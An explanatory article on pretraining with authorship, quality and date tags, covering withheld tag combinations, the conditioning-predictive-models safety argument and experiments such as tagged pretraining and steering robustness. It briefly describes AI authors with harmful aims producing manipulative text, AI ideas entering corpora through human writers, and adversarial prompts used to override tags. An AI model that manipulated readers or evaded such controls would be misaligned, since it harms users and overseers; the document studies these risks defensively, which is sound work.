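# Pretraining experiments that withhold tag combinations, and what they show about authorship tags

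## Authorship tags and the combinations a corpus lacks

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of documents from the tokens before it. The trained model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

Most pretraining corpora contain only the text of each document, although the people who assemble them usually also know details such as where and when it appeared. A *tag* is a label attached to a training document that gives its author type, quality, date or source. A *control token* is a tag written as a special token, which the model reads before the text. A user can also set it at inference, when the model is in use.

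Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described an early large model of this kind, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of training text. Every training sequence opened with a code for its source. A product review in their format starts with the code Reviews, continues with "Rating: 5.0" and only then comes to the reviewer's own words. With "Rating: 1.0" in that place, the model produced a complaint about a flimsy case and a screen protector that did not fit. In symbols, the model learns

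p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c),

where x is the text and c is the code, so that the code bears on every token, including the first.

An authorship tag uses the same idea to label who or what wrote the text. For example, a recipe for lentil soup might open with the line "author: human, quality: ordinary, date: March 2019, source: cooking forum".

Training of this sort is generally called *conditional pretraining*, and it has many versions. Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, derived their tags from preference scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used web addresses, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) added fine-grained quality scores. Large released models use tags too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was pretrained on about 17.6 trillion tokens, with readable tags for content type, language, domain and source.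 All these tags describe where a text comes from, what it is about or how good it is, but not whether a human or an AI wrote it.

### Cells, support and withheld pairs

Two tags with several values each form a grid, and each combination of values is a *cell*. The table shows the grid for author and quality. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human specialists have managed.

| | Ordinary quality | Superhuman quality |
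|---|---|---|
| **Human author** | Forum posts, news reports, most textbooks | Empty |
| **AI author** | Routine chatbot answers, machine-written web pages | Games by modern chess engines |

The *support* is the set of cells that occur in the training data, here three of the four. The remaining cell is an unseen pair. A model trained on this corpus has read many documents with the human tag and some with the superhuman tag, but none with both. If an experimenter empties a cell on purpose, while each of its two values still appears in other cells, the cell is a *withheld pair*. Both values must appear elsewhere because, if the experimenter dropped every superhuman document, the superhuman tag would be a control token the model had never read, and its output would not show how it combines two tags it knows.

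A corpus normally lacks many tag combinations. Two author types, five quality grades, thirty years and a thousand sources make 300,000 combinations, and a website that closed in 2005 has no text from later years. Most of these gaps are of no concern, but control tokens let a user request any combination, including the missing ones, and the model will always write something. Keskar and colleagues tried one such request. They combined the code for an American politics forum with an opening in French, a pairing they had not found in the training data. The model continued in French with a complaint about US immigration policy, laid out as a forum post. The result is encouraging, but it is a single printed sample without a score.

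### Why the human, superhuman cell matters

The argument that this gap matters comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of how one might use powerful language models safely. It treats a pretrained model as a *predictor* of what text would appear in its training data under given conditions, and compares the procedure that collects the data to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt or tag is then an observation from which the predictor infers what sort of world, and what sort of author, would have produced it. In a reply to a reader, Hubinger and colleagues called this inference machinery a conceptual handle and did not expect to find it literally inside a network.

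Their basic proposal is to prompt the predictor for human work, such as the AI safety research that capable people would write. They consider text by humans, even unusual ones, fairly safe to sample. They consider text by AI systems riskier, because some of those systems might have harmful aims and a good imitation of a manipulative document is itself manipulative.

Asking for very good work gets in the way of asking for human work, because quality is evidence about the author. Their example is "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990 the likeliest explanation of such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

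P(AI | high quality) / P(human | high quality) = [P(high quality | AI) / P(high quality | human)] × [P(AI) / P(human)].

Suppose, for illustration, that one document in a hundred has an AI author, and that one AI document in a hundred reaches the requested quality, compared with one human document in ten thousand. The odds favour a human author by 99 to 1 before the request specifies quality, and are about even afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues expect the odds of an AI author to rise as AI systems get better and write a larger share of the internet. The danger remains even if the corpus contains no examples of malign AI. A predictor only needs to give some probability to such systems existing, and a sufficiently improbable request can raise that probability considerably. Their example is a request for a complete solution to AI alignment that appears within a year.

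A user can add a "human" authorship tag to the "superhuman" tag to rule out an AI author, and a predictor that gave full weight to both would discard the AI explanation. But no document in the corpus has both tags, so training did not directly test what the model does with the combination. The model could write as AI systems write at that level, with the human tag changing little beyond the tone, or it could produce an ordinary human essay. Readers would easily spot the ordinary essay, but not AI work under a human label, particularly if they cannot judge superhuman work.

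### What the original proposals asked of tags

Hubinger and colleagues first recommended metadata for a related problem. They wanted to request text such as a research forum's posts from a future year, but they suspected from informal tests of GPT-3.5 that models tend to respond with fiction written today about the future. If every training document carried its real date and web address, a user could set both directly, and the model would be less likely to treat the request as a story. The tags should also help distinguish serious work from parody.

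Their suggested format, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, is a metadata block with the address and date between an opening and a closing marker. The two fields come in random order, and the block sits at a random point in the document. The random placement makes the model sometimes predict the block from the text before it, so that a user can insert the opening marker anywhere and see which addresses and dates the model assigns high probability. Keskar and colleagues had already used their codes in reverse, ranking sources for a given sentence by p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c). Not every tagged model allows this. Partway through the pretraining of *Step 3.5 Flash*, the developers began masking the tags out of the training loss, so the model still saw the tags but was no longer trained to predict them.

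A document's address and date don't state what type of author wrote it. A date can help indirectly, as the chess example suggests, because a strong game dated 1990 probably had human players. But a game dated 1990 and played at the level of a 2022 engine is another combination the corpus lacks. Authorship tags come up only in the list of open problems, where Hubinger and colleagues ask whether developers could identify model outputs in the corpus, tag them, and use the tag to tell when a model is predicting another model. Here the researcher reads the tag as a diagnostic. Setting the tag to "human" to steer the model is a stronger use, and it is the one that requires a combination the corpus lacks.

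They also consider deleting AI text from the corpus, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. They see several weaknesses in this approach. A single missed AI document contradicts the rule the model was supposed to learn, nobody knows how to control which rule it does learn, and a capable AI could get its ideas into the corpus through human writers. Tagging loses less data than deletion and lets the model learn from the contrast between human and AI authors, but it is just as vulnerable to AI ideas entering through human writers.

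Hubinger and colleagues want to steer a model away from AI authors, whereas *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (Dearnaley, 2024) proposes steering it towards a well-behaved AI author. Training text would show humans as they are and AI systems that always act for the good of humanity, with an opening and a closing tag around everything the AI says, does or thinks. At inference, software would start the model just after the opening tag and halt it if it produced the closing one, so that it never writes as a human except when quoting.

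In Dearnaley's first version of the idea, people would write the tagged examples, which would make up perhaps less than 0.1 percent of the training set. The 2024 version proposes a wholly synthetic corpus of up to a quadrillion tokens, which would cost around $40 billion to write and review. The first version depends heavily on the AI tag keeping its meaning in combinations absent from training, because such a small share of the corpus cannot cover every subject, style and level of difficulty.

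These schemes all assume that someone knows who wrote each document. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) gives some reason to be confident that models could do the labelling, but it also distinguishes four cases, since the ideas and the prose can each come from a human or an AI. A tag with two values cannot represent an AI's idea in a human's words. If the labeller marks such documents "human", brilliant work of mixed origin will appear under the tag combination that was supposed to be absent from the corpus, and the model being trained will learn to associate the combination with that work.

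Automatic labelling also looks risky. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared human and AI texts in three German corpora (chat messages, local news and textbook summaries) and found that features which mark AI text in one can mark human text in another. Several models tended to answer wrongly when asked who had written a text. A classifier tuned on news could therefore systematically mislabel many chat messages, which is worse than random error because a model trained on those labels can learn the pattern.

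### Three reasons for an empty cell

A combination of tags may be missing from the training set because an experimenter removed the documents that carry it. The experimenter can then ask the model for that combination and compare what it writes with the removed documents. When a combination is missing for any other reason, no such documents are readily available for comparison.

A cell may also be empty or nearly empty because such documents are rare in the world. Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, imagined tagging documents with the writer's estimated IQ and education, and with whether the text had been extensively edited. A user could then ask for edited, postdoctoral work from the 145–160 band. Few documents meet all three conditions, though some surely do. The essay then tries a band of 175–180, "if the model can extrapolate numbers well",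 for which the corpus may have no documents. What a model should infer from a gap depends on whether the documents are rare or were removed. If a corpus contains a million machine games at some level of play and no human ones, a model may reasonably conclude that a game at that level with a human tag is mislabelled or involves cheating. But an experimenter who deleted the human games would leave exactly the same corpus. The model cannot distinguish the two cases from the tagged games alone, even though the right answer differs between them.

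Finally, a combination may be missing because the documents cannot exist yet, as with texts genuinely dated next year. Hubinger and colleagues note that training data span many dates, so a model might reasonably treat its corpus as one that could have continued a little longer, but it might equally learn a hard cutoff. Documents with later dates will eventually exist, and anyone can then check the model's forecast against them.

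Human work of superhuman quality is harder to classify, because it depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means beyond anything a human society could ever do, the combination is a contradiction and no text will ever have it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a request at that level almost guarantees that the model predicts an AI author. They hope to make safe the requests for work that a typical person could not do but some conceivable group of people could, given enough time. Some of that work already exists but is scarce. The rest, such as the results of a research programme ten years from now, has not been written yet.

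No published pretraining experiment appears to have withheld combinations of author and quality tags, or of author and date tags. The evidence on these combinations is therefore indirect. It comes from theory, from experiments that withheld other combinations (the best-known is translation between two languages never paired in training), and from the behaviour of large models whose developers were not testing for this.

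## What tagged pretraining has shown when no combination is withheld

Testing a model on an unseen pair of tags is informative only if each tag works on its own. If quality tags have no effect on a model, it will fail to write superhuman work under a human tag whether or not that combination was withheld from training. Several groups have measured how well single tags work in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some work well, but quality tags, which a test combining authorship and quality would need, have a mixed record.

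### Good and bad tokens

Most later work on quality tags starts from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Korbak and colleagues wanted a model to learn from objectionable text without imitating it. Deleting the text loses data, and training the behaviour away afterwards is hard because large models resist forgetting.

They cut each document into segments, using sentences for prose and lines for computer code. An automatic scorer R rated each segment xⁱ, and a threshold t turned the rating into one of two control tokens:

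cⁱ = "good" if R(xⁱ) ≥ t, otherwise "bad".

Each control token came directly before the segment it labelled, and the model learned to predict both the tokens and the text. Keskar and colleagues had instead put their codes at the start of a whole sequence. Labelling each sentence or line separately worked substantially better, perhaps because one insult in a long polite article then affects only one label.

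The experiments used small models, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text, on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and following the official style guide for Python code. A classifier scored toxicity, a detector flagged personal details such as email addresses and card numbers, and a program checked code style. For personal information and code, the threshold was zero, so a segment got the bad token if it had even one detected violation.

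To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with a good token. The average toxicity score across 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Part of this control came from setting the probability of both control tokens to zero during generation in the toxicity and personal-information tasks, so the model could not write a bad token partway through and then produce the kind of text that token marks.

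Using the tokens from the start also helped. A model that had them throughout pretraining ended with a personal-information score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that was pretrained normally on half of the data and used the preference scores only for the other half. Tagging had little effect on general ability as measured by GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The tagged models for toxicity and personal information scored 71.4 and 72.5, against 72.1 for ordinary models. But the tagged code model did worse than an ordinary one at solving programming problems.

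Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the tagged models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores had not stopped getting worse. Evidently, hostile text that follows the good token can partly override its effect.

### Web addresses and finer tags

A model trained only on tagged text can do worse on untagged text. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely their model's predictions matched GPT-3's, and the match improved slightly when they left the control token off a random 1 percent of sentences. They suspected that untagged text is too different from what a fully tagged model sees in training, but they did not report the size of this effect separately.

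In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model trained with tags performs without them. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text and computed the training loss only over the document itself, as *Step 3.5 Flash* did for part of its run. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with a domain before every document, averaged 50.3 percent on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense when the questions had no domain in front, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model. On a set of hard school science questions, the score fell from 42.7 to 28.8.

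The remedy, called MeCo, is to train on text with addresses for the first 90 percent of training and on plain text for the last 10 percent. This raised the average to 56.7. The MeCo model reached that average with 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion an ordinary model needed. Each figure comes from a single training run. One benchmark rose by 5.2 points, while another fell by 1.6.

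The speed-up persists even when the tags are meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7, and they concluded that grouping documents by origin is enough. With only the last part of the domain, such as "org", the average fell to 56.2. An authorship tag with the values "human" and "AI" would divide the corpus even more coarsely, so it is unlikely to make training much faster, and its value would have to come from control.

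Metadata other than web addresses has helped less. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tagged 90 percent of the text and left 10 percent untagged, mixing the two throughout. The model trained with full web addresses matched the final score of ordinary training after 60 billion tokens. Quality scores and tags for topic and format did not speed up training. They also found no gain from the MeCo schedule, and they suggest that differences in data, model and test software may explain this.

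The same group partly revised this result in *Beyond URLs*. Their earlier quality tag was very coarse, with only three grades, because the corpus excluded pages scoring below 3 out of 5 and the scores were rounded. In the follow-up, they multiplied the unrounded score by ten, which gave values from 25 to 50. They also had a language model write free-form descriptions of topic and format instead of choosing from fixed lists. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, where ordinary training scored 46.7.

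| Tag | Placed before the document | Placed after the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three grades | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed lists | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The differences are small, although the researchers averaged three runs for each setting that beat ordinary training. Finer tags did better when they came before the document. When the tag came after the document, the model had to predict it from the text, and the finer quality score did worse than the coarse one. The model predicted the two-digit scores accurately, and the researchers suspect that it specialised in this task at the expense of others. With the tag at the end, a user also has no tag to set before the model starts writing.

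The gains from two useful tags did not add together when the tags were combined. A model trained with both the web address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but finished about level with ordinary training. In the earlier study, Fan and colleagues had combined the address with the coarse quality score, and their model ended at 46.1, below ordinary training. They suspect that the two tags sort documents into conflicting groups. These combinations all occurred in training, so tags can interfere with each other even when the model has seen them together. The scores measure how much the models learned, but no one tested whether a model's output matched both tags at once.

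*Beyond URLs* also contains the closest thing to a test of authorship. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on each model's internal activity to see what information it held. One probe predicted which of 13 journalists had written an article in the Guardian newspaper, and another predicted a page's quality grade. The model trained without metadata did worst on both tasks. Models trained with web addresses or freely worded topics did best on authorship, and those trained with web addresses or fine-grained quality scores did best on quality.

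The authorship task was easy, since probes on the later layers reached 100 percent accuracy. All 13 authors were also human. The result makes it plausible that metadata helps a model distinguish writing styles, but it doesn't show whether the model would separate human from AI authors in the same way, or write differently when a user changed the tag.

### Setting a single tag at inference

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a user sets the tag. Starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org made samples from both the MeCo model and an ordinary model less toxic, but the effect was larger in the MeCo model. The ordinary model presumably responded a little because its training text contained enough web addresses.

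They also made up a web address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz and socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. They chose each address without trying alternatives. With these addresses, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's barely changed. They attribute a six-point gain on a commonsense benchmark to factquizmaster.com in their introduction, but to factmonster.com, a real trivia site, in their detailed results. The score with factmonster.com was 60.9, compared with 54.7 without an address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The evidence that invented addresses help is therefore the half-point rise in the average.

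An invented address is a new value of one tag, and the model can interpret it because it contains familiar words. If the tags had been random strings instead of addresses, the model would have had no way to interpret a new one. In an unseen pair of tag values, both values are familiar and only their combination is new.

Fan and colleagues strengthened the effect of a tag with a method called classifier-free guidance. The model computes its raw scores for the next token twice, once with an empty tag (L₀) and once with the chosen tag (L₁), and the program then exaggerates the difference:

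L = L₀ + γ(L₁ − L₀).

Setting γ to 0 ignores the tag, setting it to 1 applies the tag normally, and larger values amplify it. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 medical and 50 historical prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness and relevance. With tags for a health article, the average rating was 8.01 when the tag was empty, 8.26 when it was applied normally and 9.07 with γ at 1.5. The equivalent averages for history tags were 5.35, 5.23 and 7.15. Topic and format tags, which had not sped up training, steered the output quite well once amplified.

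The top quality grade gave less consistent results. Amplifying it raised the medical rating from 8.20 to 8.69 and the historical rating from 5.36 to 6.45. But an ordinary model that had never trained with quality tags scored 7.04 on history when given the same words and the same amplification, so training with the tag doesn't clearly explain the gain. These results are a weak basis for testing human authorship combined with superhuman quality, because that test needs a quality tag that reliably changes how good the work is.

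Some printed samples show that a tag poorly suited to the subject can change the facts in an answer as well as its style. The researchers asked the model why Julius Caesar was assassinated, using tags for a personal blog on fashion and beauty. With the tags at normal strength, the model gave a political motive and then turned to Roman clothing. When the tags were strengthened to γ = 2, it gave his taste in makeup as the reason, and at γ = 4 it gave his jewellery. A human tag on superhuman work would have to leave the quality of the reasoning unchanged.

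### Short prompts and the skill of guessing

Training with web addresses helped Fan and colleagues' models only when the test showed five worked examples before each question. The models then averaged 47.8 with addresses in training and 46.7 without, compared with 46.9 and 46.7 when the test showed no examples. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that they tested on artificial languages.

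A grammar in their experiment is a set of rules that expands a starting symbol, level by level, into a string. At each of five levels, a program picked one of two rule sets with equal probability, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Five two-way labels recorded the choices. For some models, half of the training strings were preceded by the first label, the first three or all five, and the rest by blanks. For a comparison model, all the strings were preceded by blanks. The researchers then gave each model the openings of strings, without labels, and checked whether it completed them grammatically. The table gives the proportion of correct completions.

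| Labels shown in training | Opening of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The proposed mechanism rests on splitting the prediction into two parts. Let x be the opening, y the continuation and j the set of labels. Then

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) p(j | x).

The factor p(j | x) is the model's prediction of the labels from the opening, and p(y | x, j) is its prediction of the continuation once the labels are known. When the labels precede a string, the model can read them, and the training loss skips them. It is therefore trained to infer labels only on the strings with blanks, while the comparison model has to infer them on every string. After a short opening, the labelled model infers the labels poorly and often continues with the wrong rules. A longer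 opening makes the labels easy to infer, and the model then benefits from having learned the separate grammars well.

Probes on the models' internal activity support this account. After five symbols, the probes could recover the labels no better than chance from models that had trained with three or five labels, and by 50 to 100 symbols most of the gap to the comparison model had closed. The loss results fit less easily. Average loss on strings without labels was almost identical for all the models, even near the start of the string, so a developer who tracked only the loss would have missed a fall from 81 percent to zero. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better continuations make up for worse guesses.

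An authorship tag could have the same side effect. A model that is usually given a document's author gets less training in inferring it, so when a user leaves the tag blank and types a short prompt, the model may infer the author less accurately than an untagged model would. A test of unseen pairs should therefore set both tags explicitly. If one were blank, a failure might come from inferring that tag poorly rather than from the unseen combination.

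### When the text contradicts the tag

In an ordinary model, the guess p(j | x) depends entirely on the preceding text, so whoever writes that text controls the guess. A few sentences in the style of a web forum can make the model write like the forum. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, set out to build a model whose tags could not be overridden by such text.

They replaced the good and bad tokens with 844 features of meaning and style. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns, many of which match a theme people can describe. The researchers ran their corpus through an existing Google model, discarded unclear patterns and merged similar ones. In training, each segment of about 256 tokens came with a list of some features it contained and usually some it lacked. A separate part of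 the network processes this list. The part that generates the text can use it, but nothing in the text can alter it.

A separate channel is of no use if the model ignores it, and the researchers explain when training gives a model reason to pay attention. Let C be the preceding text, Y the next segment and F the listed features. The average loss of a model without the features cannot fall below the entropy H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the next segment that remains after reading the context. With the features the floor is H(Y | C, F). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

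I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F).

The information a tag adds is how much the features it encodes reveal about the next segment beyond what the context has already revealed. It equals the drop in the best achievable loss when the model can use those features. Suppose a tag has two values and the segment fully determines which one applies. If the context leaves the values equally likely, the tag adds one bit. If the context already makes one value 99 percent likely, the tag adds about 0.08 bits, and training does little to make the model use it.

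Castillo and colleagues therefore made the context less informative. They cut documents at 15 percent of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so that a page about soil might run into one about court procedure. At these joins, the list of absent features contained those that the original continuation would have shown most strongly. The preceding text was then misleading, and only the features indicated what came next.

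The calculation also applies when the earlier information is another tag. If every superhuman document in a corpus has an AI author, the author tag adds no information to the superhuman tag on those documents. Training therefore does not reward using the author tag there, however useful it is on ordinary documents.

The resulting model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters. In the main tests, a user requested a concept through the feature channel, and an attacker added text to the prompt to remove the concept from the reply. When a language model wrote and refined the attack prompts, Mancelle-3B kept about 90 percent of its steering. Two instruction-following models of similar size, which received the concept in the prompt, kept 26 and 19 percent. When the attacker could directly adjust the numerical form of the added tokens, Mancelle-3B kept about 80 percent.

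Part of this robustness comes from later training. Another model of similar size was fine-tuned on the same steered conversations and given the concept in its prompt. It kept 73 to 85 percent against the written attacks, depending on how the prompt expressed the concept, but only 33 to 42 percent against the numerical ones. The model with the feature channel also did much better in a more closely matched comparison at 400 million parameters.

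Mancelle-3B wrote less fluently than the two instruction-following models, which had far more training. Attacks that directly altered the network's internal activity weakened its steering about as much as they weakened other methods. The result still matters for authorship tags because, without such protection, a human tag might stop influencing the output once the preceding text began to read like AI writing.

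### Combinations that the models had met

None of these groups removed a combination from training and then asked a model for it. Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for their three tasks, so no model had to avoid toxic language and personal information at once. Gao and colleagues used one kind of metadata at a time. Fan and colleagues used up to three together, but only in combinations found on real web pages, and their scored steering tests used natural combinations, such as a health topic in a knowledge article. The artificial languages of Higuchi and colleagues form the tidiest grid, with 32 grammars. Leaving one out would have been easy, but their program drew all 32 with equal probability.

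Castillo and colleagues came closest to testing the model on something new. They kept their 100 test concepts out of training, and the model received each one as a blend of the 844 features, so some of the exact blends were probably new too. The prompts were unrelated to the concepts, but the model had already trained on about 361,000 conversations that pair an instruction with an unrelated theme. The shuffled documents also mismatched features with the preceding text rather than with each other. The appendices also cover steering away from a concept, other attacks and training without the shuffling. None of these experiments sorts requests by how often their features had occurred together, so a model could do well on all of them and still fail on pairs of features it had never seen together.

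## What the training data leave undecided about an unseen pair

Pretraining lowers a model's average loss over the documents it reads. Let w(a, q) be the share of documents with author tag a and quality tag q, and let p̂(x | a, q) be the probability that the model gives to a text x under those tags. The average loss is

L = Σ w(a, q) · E[−log p̂(x | a, q)],

where the sum runs over the cells and E is the average over texts from each cell. For a withheld pair, w is zero and the term vanishes. Two models that predict every other cell perfectly therefore reach the same loss, however differently they write for the withheld pair. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, start from the same problem: two models can agree under all observed conditions and disagree elsewhere. More documents from the seen cells do not help, and neither does a validation set drawn from those cells.

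Training still influences what the model writes for an unseen pair, because the model uses the same parameters for every pair. But the output also depends on the model's architecture, its starting parameters and how the optimiser adjusts them.

### Four rules for one empty cell

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a feature such as an explicit list of assumptions occurs at a rate of 0.1 in ordinary human text, 0.4 in ordinary AI text and 0.8 in superhuman AI text. The experimenter withholds superhuman human text. A model could have learned any of the following four rules.

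| Rule | Human, ordinary | AI, ordinary | AI, superhuman | Human, superhuman (withheld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Author tag only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Quality tag only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inference about the cause | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | About 0.8 if 1% of tags are wrong |

Under the *additive rule*, each tag shifts the log-odds of the feature by the same amount regardless of the other tag's value. The odds in the three seen cells are 1/9, 2/3 and 4. Changing the author from human to AI and raising the quality from ordinary to superhuman each multiply the odds by 6. The odds for the withheld pair are therefore (1/9) × 4 ÷ (2/3) = 2/3, which is a rate of 0.4.

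A model that obeys only the author tag on the unseen pair could be following a short decision tree that uses 0.1 if the author is human and checks the quality if the author is an AI. The opposite tree checks the quality first, uses 0.8 for anything superhuman, and checks the author only for ordinary text. Both trees fit the seen pairs exactly. On the unseen pair, each tree obeys one tag and ignores the other, which is called *tag neglect*. Similarly, translation models can write in the wrong language when a user requests a language pair absent from training.

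A preference for simple rules doesn't obviously favour any of these, since the additive rule and the two trees each need three numbers. "Additive" is also ambiguous, because the result depends on the scale. Adding plain probabilities gives 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.5. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) mentions a related approach, matrix completion, which fills gaps in a table by assuming that the table has low rank. The lowest-rank completion here gives 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 0.2. Log-odds are the natural scale for a language model, because it computes a raw score for each possible next token and differences between these scores are log-odds. If the two tags contribute separately to the scores, the additive rule follows for each token. An experimenter with data from all four cells can check the rule with an interaction contrast, a number that is zero when the rule holds.

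The fourth rule treats the tags as evidence about who wrote the text, as the predictor of Hubinger and colleagues would. Suppose that humans write 0.01 percent of superhuman texts and that 1 percent of author tags are wrong in either direction. For a superhuman text with a human tag, Bayes' rule gives

P(AI) / P(human) = [P(human tag | AI) / P(human tag | human)] × [P(AI | superhuman) / P(human | superhuman)]
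= (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.9999 / 0.0001) ≈ 101.

It is about 99 percent likely that an AI wrote the text. The model should then produce the feature at a rate of about 0.8, because genuine human work of this quality hardly affects the average.

This conclusion depends heavily on the tags' error rate. In the last column below, the assumed rate of the feature in genuine human work of superhuman quality is 0.4.

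| Author tags that are wrong | Probability of an AI author | Predicted rate of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 0.76 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.44 |
| None | 0% | 0.40 |

If tags are never wrong, the human tag establishes who the author is, but not what such an author would write. The 0.4 in the last row is an assumption taken from the additive rule, and no document in the corpus supports or contradicts it.

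At an error rate of 1 percent, a model that infers the cause behaves almost exactly like one that ignores the author tag. The developer could tell them apart by correcting tags and retraining, because more reliable tags should change what the first model infers, while the second might still ignore them. A model could learn how reliable the tags are from ordinary documents, some of which carry a human tag but read like machine text.

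At these error rates, an unfiltered corpus would have about a hundred mislabelled AI texts in this cell for every human-written one, and the training loss would directly reward AI-like writing under the human tag. The example depends on the experimenter removing every text that carries both tags, including the mislabelled ones.

### Multiplying single-tag distributions

Instead of leaving the combination to the network, a developer can calculate it from what the model has learned about each tag separately. The usual formula is

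p(x | a, q) ∝ p(x | a) p(x | q) / p(x).

A text scores highly if it is typical of both the author and the quality. Dividing by p(x) avoids counting twice what is common in all text. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) examines this method in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

To derive the formula, start from Bayes' rule, p(x | a, q) = p(a, q | x) p(x) / p(a, q), and assume that the two tags are independent once the text is known:

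p(a, q | x) = p(a | x) p(q | x).

Applying Bayes' rule to each factor gives the product formula, up to a constant that does not depend on x. The assumption means that someone who has read the text learns nothing more about its quality from hearing who wrote it. This is plausible for a short chess problem but less so for a proof too long to check, where learning that a strong AI system wrote it would reasonably raise a reader's confidence.

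The formula also requires single-tag distributions from a population that includes the pair. A corpus that withholds the pair does not contain these distributions, because its p(x | human) describes only ordinary human text and its p(x | superhuman) describes only AI text. The independence assumption also fails in this corpus, because the probability of the two tags together is zero for every text, even one that looks somewhat human and somewhat superhuman.

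In the invented example, the rate the formula predicts for the withheld pair depends on how many documents each cell contributes. The predicted odds are (1/9) × 4 divided by the odds of the feature in the whole corpus. With equal numbers of documents in the three cells, the predicted rate is 0.37, close to the additive rule. If nearly all documents are ordinary human text, it is close to 0.8, as if the author tag did not exist. If nearly all are superhuman AI text, it is close to 0.1, as if the quality tag did not exist. A developer could move the predicted rate from one extreme to the other by collecting more of one kind of document, even if the feature's rate within each kind stayed the same.

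Gaudi and colleagues measured the damage using images of coloured handwritten digits. They compared images generated when the model was given a digit and a colour directly with images sampled from the same model using the product formula. They used classifiers to check whether each image had both attributes.

| Digit and colour pairs in training | Asked directly | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
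| All pairs, unequally common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some pairs missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

No pair was missing in the middle row, so unequal frequencies alone distorted the single-attribute distributions enough to lower the formula's score by 12 points, while direct requests still worked. Adding a training penalty for departures from independence raised the last figure in the table from 7.40 to 52.38 percent, so even a model trained to follow the formula more closely failed about half the time on missing pairs.

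### When the seen cells determine the missing one

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give conditions under which the seen cells fix the unseen ones exactly. They assume that the distribution in every cell has the form

p(x | a, q) = exp(−E₁(x, a) − E₂(x, q)) / Z(a, q).

E₁ and E₂ are called energies, and a lower energy makes a text more likely. E₁ depends on the text and its author, E₂ depends on the text and its quality, and neither depends on both tags. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

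Under this assumption, three cells of a two-by-two grid determine the fourth:

p(x | human, superhuman) ∝ p(x | human, ordinary) p(x | AI, superhuman) / p(x | AI, ordinary).

The two AI energies cancel, as do the two ordinary-quality energies, which leaves the energies for "human" and "superhuman". In the invented example, the product is 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 0.2 for texts with the feature and 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.3 for texts without it. Rescaling these to sum to one gives 0.4 and 0.6. This extends the additive rule from one feature to whole texts. Because the calculation uses cells instead of single-tag averages, the number of documents in each cell no longer affects the result.

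The result requires the energy form to hold in the world and in the trained model. If real human experts express brilliant ideas in a way that does not follow from their ordinary writing and from superhuman AI writing, the formula gives a precise but wrong answer. If the form holds in the world but not in the network, the network can fit all three training cells and still differ from the formula in the fourth. The theorem also assumes that every x is possible in every cell. A proof technique that appears only in superhuman AI text would make the denominator almost zero, and the estimate would rest on very few documents.

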